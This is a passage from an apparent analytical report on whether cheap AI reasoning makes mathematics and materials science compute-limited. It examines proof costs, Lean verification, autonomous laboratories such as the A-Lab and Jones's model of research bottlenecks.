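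For AI research, the forecast depends on which price the curve tracks. The price of a computing operation has fallen for decades, while the price of an experiment near the size of the largest training runs has risen faster than researchers' wages. To choose between these prices, a forecaster would have to know how large an experiment must be to be useful, and researchers still disagree about that.

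## Mathematics: cheap proofs and what now limits the field

Mathematicians don't need laboratories or large training runs to test most of their ideas, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. If cheap AI reasoning makes any field compute-limited, mathematics should be one of the first. Progress has been fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had won gold at a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the help of internal Claude models, of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

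### What a solved problem costs

Most published costs are for questions that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left open, or for conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The AI usually has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public library of Lean conjectures, and the system settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements cover only seven problems, and that settling some of them answers only part or a variant of the original question. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report in *h1* that a success cost $317 on average across five of the problems.

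On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solved long-standing problems or made substantial progress on them. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed each cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. An early version of GPT-6 Astra did the work, and that model was later priced about twice as high, so a customer might have paid nearly $4,000 per result.

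OpenAI's next release, in October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They came from an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much compute as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this much compute costs $100 to $1,000. They also report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

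Epoch AI ran two tests with the problems and budget fixed in advance. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026) used 492 conjectures about integer sequences, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them. FrontierMath Erdős is much harder. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 open conjectures for it. A person who solved any one of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models were tested, each with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

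The last column of this table is partly a rough calculation. It assumes that a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one or, in Epoch AI's tests, used up the whole budget.

| Date (2026) | Model or system | Problems tried | Solved | Cost per success, without failures | Cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | about $300 | about $12,000 |
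| August | Early GPT-6 Astra | unknown | 10 | under $2,000 | unknown |
| August | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 OEIS conjectures | 147 | $10 | about $130 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 68 Erdős conjectures | 2 | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
| October | Unreleased OpenAI model | about 4,000 | 372 | $100 to $1,000 | $1,100 to $11,000 |

### Why these prices don't form a cost curve

A trend fitted to the costs that exclude failures would show the price of a proof rising sixfold, falling two-hundredfold within the same month and then rising again. These swings have little to do with the price of AI reasoning.

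Counting failures multiplies the cost of a success by about 13 for the OEIS conjectures and by more than 40 for FrontierMath Erdős. Because this factor depends on the success rate, a price series that omits failures can have the wrong slope as well as being too low. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the factor for its August results. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. If every failure cost $2,000, that would mean at least $40,000 to $200,000 per result, but there is little evidence for the guess.

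With a $50 budget cap, no solved conjecture can cost more than $50, however hard it is. A tester who halved the cap would probably report fewer, cheaper proofs.

Difficulty varies even more than the accounting. A language model picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so few people had probably tried to prove them. At the other extreme, Moalla and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. The cost of that campaign is a correct price for one solved problem, but it can't be used to estimate the price of an OEIS conjecture.

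Costs vary even when the problem and the model stay the same. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős conjectures six times, each time for between $47 and $271, though the attempts differed somewhat in their settings. This nearly sixfold range is about as large as a year's fall in AI prices by some of the slower estimates.

A usable curve would need a fixed set of problems, a fixed number to solve and a price that includes failed attempts. Contest mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. PutnamBench has 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, and Moalla and colleagues estimate that Aleph Prover solved all of them for about $74 each. Their own program, h1, did so for about $18 each with the model GPT-5.5. In November, *Eureka* (2026) reported solving 670 for $0.17 each with a cheap open-weight model, including every failed attempt. But people solved these problems long ago,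 and the solutions may be in the models' training data.

The h1 tests provide three cost figures for solving research conjectures that people have already solved. A Google DeepMind agent solved 66 out of 100 with a budget of $100 per problem. The h1 program matched that result on $25 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first saving probably came from better software around the model, since Moalla and colleagues infer that the DeepMind agent also used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second came from a better model. The three figures measure the same thing, but three points over a few months are too few for a forecast.

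### How well people forecast it

Without a cost curve, forecasters have had to rely on judgement or benchmark trends. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

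Todd was more bullish than most, predicting that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The odds of a correct answer were then about 16 to 1, compared with the roughly 1 to 2 he had predicted. Todd underestimated progress in mathematics by much more than the superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that level by July.

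In this period, the serious mistake was expecting fast progress to slow down, which the agencies that forecast solar prices also did. That doesn't prove that a fitted trend would have done better, because Todd compared groups of people with each other rather than with formulas. The company leaders' better record may also reflect what they could see in their own laboratories. In 2004, funders who knew about new sequencing methods likewise made better forecasts than the price trend gave.

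Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would have revealed little about research, because the benchmark's problems have known answers. Models had reached 94% on it by the month in which the best of five models solved 3% of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems.

### What more compute buys

To judge whether compute limits mathematics, we need to know how the number of solutions responds to it. The simplest model treats each attempt as an independent draw, as *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then

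chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^K

If q is 3%, GPT-6 Astra's rate on FrontierMath Erdős, five attempts per conjecture should solve about 14% of the conjectures, and 50 attempts about 78%. These estimates hold only if every conjecture is equally hard.

Repeated attempts show that q varies greatly between problems. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. If q were 3% for every problem, six successes out of six would happen less than once in a billion tries. Astra also made 172 further attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. Extra attempts helped with only three conjectures, which Astra solved on some attempts but not others. Solving all five took over $220,000 of compute, compared with about $20,000 for the original run that solved two. The three extra solutions therefore cost more than $60,000 each, although some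 of that money went on solving the easy ones again.

Longer attempts can be a better use of compute than repeated ones, because an unfinished attempt may already contain the right strategy. On five open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that one long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching that rate with three separate attempts cost $202. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved these problems, so they were known to be solvable.

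The OEIS conjectures show most clearly how solutions rise with spending. Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. This is the same logarithmic pattern as in chess and weather forecasting, and it makes further solutions expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the conjectures with a budget of $50 each. If the pattern continues to hold, the model would solve about 49 more with a budget of $500 each. Each extra solution would cost roughly $2,900, because the model would also spend up to $450 more on each of the roughly 300 conjectures it still couldn't solve. With another tenfold increase, it would solve 49 more, at about $24,000 each.

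On this list of conjectures, 10% more compute would therefore give only about 1.4% more solutions. If the extra compute went to new conjectures of the same kind, it would give 10% more solutions. So how much extra compute helps mathematics depends largely on whether there are enough new problems to work on.

Some areas of mathematics can absorb more compute without new problems. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. Noam Elkies set a record of at least 28 in 2006, and the record didn't reach 29 until 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006 raised it to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).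 Like the fields that ran on cheap computing before, this contest has a known method and a result that others can check. But mathematicians mainly want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, and a higher record can't prove that one exists.

### Checking a proof

In software, code became easier to produce and reviewers fell behind. The same could have happened in mathematics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent worked through 700 Erdős problems in natural language and solved four open ones by itself, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that people graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". In another project, First Proof, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions by hand, and somebody has to repeat that work for every new AI system.

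Lean removes most of this burden. For FrontierMath Erdős, a separate program compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. A proof that passes is correct, so plentiful computation replaces referees' scarce time. By 10 October, 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such withdrawals and repairs normal for research at the frontier.

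The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open targets, it settled eight, but it also produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved two decades ago. The Lean version left out a condition, so h1 had correctly disproved a different claim. People can usually catch such mistakes, because a statement is much shorter than its proof. One of the major results in OpenAI's October release has a 199-page proof but a nine-line formal statement, written with standard definitions.

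Some mathematics is also hard to put into Lean. An argument may use well-known theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, and a model then has to prove those too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than finding the argument did. That work uses compute, so it makes the field more compute-limited.

### Understanding it

A correct proof can still be useless to a reader. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

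On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The mathematician David Bessis had made a similar case in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). His main example is a theorem of his own that was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Other mathematicians later used those definitions, and a 700-page book uses them too. Counting theorems would credit Bessis with one easy result and miss most of his contribution.

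Bloom's work on the FrontierMath Erdős solutions illustrates what understanding adds to a proof. One solution answers a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The question is how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two work, and Erdős conjectured that no other choice could improve on them by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra proved that the factor can be as large as one likes, but its proof doesn't show how many numbers that takes. Bloom thinks a little more work would answer this. He also rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which he found more natural. He regards his explanations as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

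There are enough mathematicians to digest a single release. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts needed two specialists for a month, an assumption made only for illustration, the total would be about 120 years of work. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the academic mathematics research community in the United States at roughly 8,000 people, so this would take 1.5% of their time for a year. A release of that size every month would take 18%, and far more in the few specialities where the papers are concentrated. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at the subject, though Litt offers this as a story to learn from, not as a prediction.

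AI can also explain proofs, and if it gets good enough at this, mathematicians will need less time to understand each paper. But nobody has yet measured how much faster a mathematician learns a new theory with its help.

### Choosing the problems

Tao (2026) worries that mathematics could run short of good problems, meaning ones that are hard enough to be instructive but still within reach. Anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but most would teach nobody anything. Tao thinks that AI is now using up the existing stock of good problems without renewing it.

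The October release shows how quickly that could happen. Leech and colleagues report that it includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. If the proofs are correct, one release solved nearly a fifth of the problems on that list.

But solving a problem can raise new ones. At least four other papers in the release cite its main result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Another paper relies on two more results from the release to show that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Tao's shortage will arrive only if people and AI find good questions more slowly than AI answers them.

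AI might learn to propose those questions as well. Braverman expects mathematicians to use it to explore and evaluate ideas, but argues that a machine can't decide what matters to people. When hard proofs were scarce, mathematicians could treat a problem's difficulty as a sign of its importance. Once proofs are easy to produce, the community has to decide directly which questions are worth talking about, and Braverman considers this a central part of its job.

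### If theorems are the progress

Many mathematicians would say that all this undervalues proof. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026) is not reassured that people will evaluate and explain what AI proves, because mathematicians are paid to prove theorems. They also teach, referee papers and go to conferences, but their employers expect these activities to lead to theorems. G. H. Hardy, whom Bessis quotes with disapproval, dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

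Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, defends the October results as real progress, although he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. He thinks people who keep raising the lack of direct uses as an objection don't understand how mathematics eventually leads to advances in science and technology. A proved theorem also stays proved, as djbinder notes, so later work can build on it even if few people have read the proof. A Lean library makes this easier, since an AI system can apply a theorem from it without understanding why the theorem is true.

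Counting theorems can also mislead, because a later theorem can cover everything an earlier one proved. The October release included a 199-page proof, the first of its kind, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in that region lie on a single line, was proved six weeks later, and the earlier theorem became a special case. A count would still include both as major theorems. If the earlier paper keeps its value, it will be because other people or AI systems can use its method.

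Data on new papers suggest that people still led most research in the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, as Quanta Magazine reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

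Whether mathematics is compute-limited therefore depends on what it is supposed to produce. If the goal is proved theorems, the field may already be close, at least where good problems are plentiful and Lean can check the answers. If the goal is human understanding, people limit the field almost by definition, because compute can help a mathematician understand a proof but can't understand it for them. Aaronson leaves room for a third possibility, in which people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. The field could then become compute-limited even by the Fields medallists' standard, if they agreed to count AI's understanding.

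OpenAI, which has more compute than any mathematics department, has announced that it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding the major results that AI produces. Most of that money will pay for mathematicians' time.

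## Materials science: when results must be made in a laboratory

Researchers have to make and measure a new battery material to find out whether it works in a battery, whereas mathematicians can check a proof by computer. AI now proposes materials much faster than laboratories can make them, so a forecast for this field has to include the price of laboratory work as well as AI reasoning.

### From prediction to use

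CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, illustrates the early steps. It began as an entry in the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make it.

A prediction starts with a candidate structure, which lists the atoms and their positions. Software then calculates whether the structure is stable:

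decomposition energy = energy of the compound − lowest energy of any mixture of other compounds with the same atoms

If the result is negative, the compound does not tend to break down into something else, at least at absolute zero. Both steps use compute. A conventional simulation of one crystal often takes days, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), but a machine-learning model trained on past simulations is much faster. One such project, led from the Toyota Research Institute, spent about $2.50 on electricity for each compound it identified, not counting the cost of the computers.

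Synthesis takes laboratory time that faster chips don't shorten. The A-Lab's robots weigh and mix powders, then put them in a furnace that heats up slowly so that ingredients don't evaporate before they react. At the published heating rates, reaching 1,000 °C takes about three hours. The furnace then holds that temperature for four hours and cools naturally.

In some recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the starting powders first formed two simpler phosphates. Turning those into CaFe₂P₂O₉ releases very little energy (0.008 electronvolts per atom), so the reaction tends to stall. The A-Lab's software found a route through a different intermediate, which left nearly ten times as much energy for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%. The software needed the results of earlier experiments to find this route.

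Characterisation, or identifying what came out of the furnace, takes an eight-minute X-ray scan and some interpretation. The published work on CaFe₂P₂O₉ ended at this step. A useful material must also pass tests of the desired property, such as how well it conducts ions. Engineers then have to scale up production, making the material in bulk from affordable ingredients and showing that it lasts. Simulations can guide both testing and scale-up, but most of the work needs equipment, staff and time.

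### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

In November 2023, researchers at Google reported that their machine-learning system GNoME had found 2.2 million promising crystal structures. They listed 384,870 as stable and described this as a tenfold expansion in known stable materials.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 41,000 of the listed compounds, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which are impractical for most uses. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures, usually with slightly different symmetry.

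The mismatch in symmetry comes from a weakness in the stability calculations. In a real crystal, the atoms of two chemically similar metals usually mix at random over the same positions. The calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero and leave out the entropy that favours mixing, so they put each metal in its own position. The database then lists an ordered "new" compound where a chemist would expect a disordered version of a known one.

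Even a perfect list would be far too long for laboratories to work through. The A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days, and at that rate it would need about 314 years to attempt every compound on GNoME's stable list. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that researchers had made only several hundred of the millions of structures that AI had predicted to be stable. More compute would lengthen the list, but would help the laboratory only if it also improved the choice of what to make first.

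### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab paper, published in the same month as GNoME's, originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days with hardly any human help.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined those compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human intervention. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered versions in its target list. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The software had looked for evidence that the target was present, but it should also have tried to explain the pattern with known materials.

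Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied with further evidence that the samples contained the right elements. But he conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported.

In the formal *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 compounds out of 57 targets, or 63%.

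The correction doesn't resolve the dispute as fully as the count of 36 successes suggests, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues' main complaint is that such versions were already known. The A-Lab usefully showed that robots can make compounds without being given a recipe, by trying recipes and improving them, but not all 36 successes were discoveries.

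The A-Lab's failures are at least as informative for a forecaster as its successes. Of the 17 targets it didn't make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. When people reground some of those samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. Only three failures came from errors in the stability calculations. With better calculations, the team would have skipped those three, raising the success rate from 67% to 70%.

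### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

In the newer A-Lab, robots work inside a sealed glovebox because the materials react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lab made 352 samples of possible battery electrolytes, with GPT-5 choosing many of the compositions. Each sample took 19 minutes to weigh out, 20 to mix and 37 to grind and prepare for the X-ray scan, but a heating cycle took 21 hours on average.

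The laboratory's two furnaces hold up to six samples each, so it can heat at most about 14 samples a day, and fewer when samples need different temperatures. Doubling the furnaces would raise the limit to about 27. With still more furnaces, grinding would limit the laboratory to about 39 a day. By the working definition, this laboratory is limited by its furnaces, because more compute would let GPT-5 spend longer choosing samples but would not add furnace space.

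Other autonomous laboratories are much faster, partly because their tasks are easier. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

| Laboratory | What counts as an experiment | Highest reported or possible rate |
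|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (2023) | Making a powder and scanning it | 21 a day (average) |
| Newer A-Lab (2026) | Making an air-sensitive powder | about 14 a day |
| Catalyst laboratory (2026) | Testing a catalyst | 30 in two hours |
| Recursion (2026) | Treating and photographing cells | about 310,000 a day |

Scientific American puts the A-Lab's current speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, but the lab still needs human help. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely.

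The best cost figures come from a chemistry laboratory rather than one that makes solids. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compares a campaign directed by people with one directed by an AI agent:

| | Directed by people | Directed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
| Experiments with some yield | 23 | 21 |
| Consumables per experiment | €4.59 | €4.26 |
| Total per experiment | €4.65 | €8.81 |
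| Total for the campaign | €233 | €203 |

In the AI-directed campaign, the model calls cost more than the chemistry, but the campaign was still 13% cheaper than the human-directed one because it needed fewer than half as many experiments. These totals can't include wages or the price of the robots, since the human-directed campaign's total is only about €3 more than the cost of its consumables.

Equipment can cost far more than chemicals. For example, a hypothetical robotic laboratory that costs $5 million, lasts five years and processes 20 samples every day would cost about $137 per sample in equipment alone. Real prices vary widely. Scientific American mentions a $1 million robotic system for studying the microbes in cows' guts and a $47 million system at a US national laboratory.

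Confirmed new materials are much rarer than samples. The Toyota-led project chose six finalists and reported one new crystal in 2024. In 2025, a group led from Singapore searched the same class of compounds and found two. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years, so counts this low can still be good results. But they are too small to give a reliable yearly rate.

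### Is there an experience curve?

These figures don't form an experience curve. The newer A-Lab processes fewer samples a day than the older one because its materials are harder to handle. Each laboratory also counts a different product, and most don't publish a full cost per sample.

Researchers in this area usually report an acceleration factor instead. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) defines this as the number of experiments the usual method needs to reach a given target, divided by the number a new method needs. If the usual method needs 50 experiments and the new one needs 23, the factor is about 2.2. The factor is useful for comparing search methods, but it leaves out the cost of the experiments and depends on how good the usual method was. A series of acceleration factors from different laboratories therefore would not show whether materials research is getting cheaper.

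There is weak evidence of learning inside a single laboratory. In the newer A-Lab, the number of samples that were both reasonably pure and good at conducting ions rose from one of the first 75 that AI proposed (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). If that rise continued, the cost of a good sample would fall quickly even with the same furnaces. But the rise could be due to chance. If the true success rate had never changed, the last group would still have had at least four of the five successes about 18% of the time. After the 289th sample, Fei and colleagues also added a statistical model to help choose compositions, so any improvement may have come partly from better software rather than experience.

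The original A-Lab had a clearer mechanism for learning. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to predict the outcomes of some untested recipes, so it could skip them. This could reduce the number of possible recipes for a target by up to 80%. Each experiment can make later ones unnecessary, as long as the later targets involve the same reactions. A laboratory that moves to a new family of materials has to rebuild much of that knowledge.

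As in mathematics, a usable curve would need a fixed task and a price that includes failures. The task would be limited to one class of material and one standard of proof, and the price would also include equipment and repairs. Collecting enough data would take years, and the equipment might change several times before then.

### What scientists say is holding them up

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, looks at the same problem across science. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI, and they mostly spent the time on more research.

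Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

We would expect a growing backlog if AI speeds up only the early steps. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a month, and AI raises the number of ideas worth testing from 20 to 30 a month. After a year the laboratory has 120 untested ideas and still gets 20 results a month. It benefits only if the 20 ideas it picks each month are better than before.

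*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of all survey respondents named experiments or data collection as their main constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third. Laboratory work is more often the main constraint in those fields than among respondents overall, but most scientists there named a different one.

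Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. In a laboratory field, as Gamble points out, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment, so demand for laboratory time can increase when predictions become easier to make.

These are opinions from people recruited through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. The survey can't show how much a field's output would rise with more compute or more furnaces.

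A study that measured output directly would be better evidence, but MIT has disowned one that appeared to do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company's materials laboratory discover 44% more materials. Prominent economists praised it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its removal from the public archive where it had appeared, so the 44% figure is not reliable evidence for a forecast.

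### If computation became free

Suppose a materials project costs $1 million, of which 20% is for computation and 80% is for laboratory work. If laboratory costs stay the same, the project will cost $800,000 even when computation is free, so AI can't save more than 20%, however capable or cheap it becomes.

If the price of computation fell 13-fold in a year, most of that saving would come in the first year. The total would drop to about $815,000, and all later price falls together could save only about $15,000 more. Cheaper screening had a similarly small effect on the cost of a new drug.

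The 20% limit assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. If better simulations let researchers skip some of them, cheap computation can save much more, as this table shows.

| Change | Computation | Laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Computation becomes free | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Twice as much computation, half the experiments | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
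| Ten times as much computation at a thirteenth of the price, half the experiments | $154,000 | $400,000 | $554,000 |

Doubling the computation to avoid half the experiments saves as much as making computation free. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many experiments an extra dollar of computation can replace, which can't be inferred from the price of computation.

### Could simulation replace the experiments?

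In *La Agente Óptima*, using AI to run the campaign added roughly €100 to its cost, mostly for model calls, and saved about €130 of consumables. If model prices fell 13-fold, the campaign would cost about €106, less than half as much as the one directed by people. Counting wages and equipment would probably make the saving larger, since the campaign with AI needed 27 fewer experiments. But this is a single comparison, and the cost can't fall below the €98 of consumables unless the AI needs even fewer experiments.

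Laboratories can also replace some slow measurements with quick ones. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose an agent that takes a quick, low-resolution measurement and predicts the result of the slow, high-resolution one. It takes the slow measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain. If the predictions are good, compute replaces some instrument time, though experiments are still needed.

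More compute could improve the stability calculations too. Leeman and colleagues suggest that predictions neglect disorder partly because it is hard to model at a reasonable computing cost. If cheaper computing made it routine to model disorder, databases would contain fewer materials wrongly listed as new, and laboratories would waste less time on them.

Even if a simulation correctly predicts that a compound is stable, researchers may not be able to make it. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between the calculated stability of their targets and the A-Lab's success in making them, although all the targets were close to stable. To replace synthesis experiments, a simulation would also have to predict which intermediates form, how fast they react and what evaporates during the reaction.

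AI might learn to do this from examples, as AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes, but chemists don't yet have a comparable set of examples. The A-Lab's recipe models learned from about 33,000 published procedures, but scientists seldom publish their failures, and most records give only the ingredients, the heating conditions and the final product. The A-Lab is now installing a furnace that tracks reactions as they happen, which should supply some of the missing data. Simulations may eventually replace many experiments, but training them will first require many laboratory experiments.

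## Signs that a field is becoming compute-limited

Cheaper AI reasoning should speed up some fields much more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) attributes the difference to the share of a field's research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow the field's overall progress. A price curve covers only AI's productivity, so forecasters have to look outside the price data for signs that a field is becoming compute-limited.

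### Jones's model

In the model, a research institution divides a fixed budget among tasks so as to make as much progress as it can. For a given budget and state of knowledge,

progress ∝ 1 / [γ × a^b + (1 − γ) × h^b]^(1/b)

Here γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that AI does, a is the cost of having AI do one unit of research work, and h is the cost of having a person do it. The exponent b measures how strong bottlenecks are, from 0 (weak) to 1 (strong). Jones derives it from a parameter θ (theta) using b = θ/(θ − 1). A more negative θ means stronger bottlenecks, as does a more negative exponent s in the two-input formula for compute and labour.

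Suppose AI does half of a field's tasks at a quarter of the human cost, and θ is −1, so b is 0.5. With h set to 1, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75, and progress is 1/0.75², or 1.78. AI's share of spending is 0.25/0.75, or a third. If AI then becomes free, the bracket shrinks to 0.5 and progress rises to 4, which is only 2.25 times as fast as before because people still do half the tasks.

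A price curve gives *a*, and wages help to estimate *h*, but *γ* and *b* must be estimated from other sources. The table continues the same example. Each cell gives the pace of progress relative to the start, then AI's share of the research budget. The table assumes that AI has the same cost advantage on the tasks it takes over as on those it already does.

| AI's cost per unit of work | AI does 50% of tasks | 80% of tasks | 95% of tasks |
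|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a person's | 1.0; 33% | 1.6; 67% | 2.0; 90% |
| 13 times lower | 1.7; 12% | 5.8; 36% | 17; 72% |
| 169 times lower | 2.1; 4% | 11; 13% | 75; 42% |

At Roodman's estimated average rate, AI's price would fall 13-fold, or one row of the table, each year. If AI kept doing the same tasks, two years of this would roughly double the pace of progress and cut AI's share of the budget from 33% to 4%. As in Tadepalli's model, the field would become less compute-limited as AI got cheaper. After one year, AI would have to do about 88% of the tasks to account for half of the spending.

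The strength of bottlenecks, θ, matters just as much. Jones takes −1 as a typical value from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams with different people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. With θ at −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's range for AI research, free AI would speed up the field in the example about 33-fold instead of 2.25-fold.

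Jones also argues from everyday experience that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

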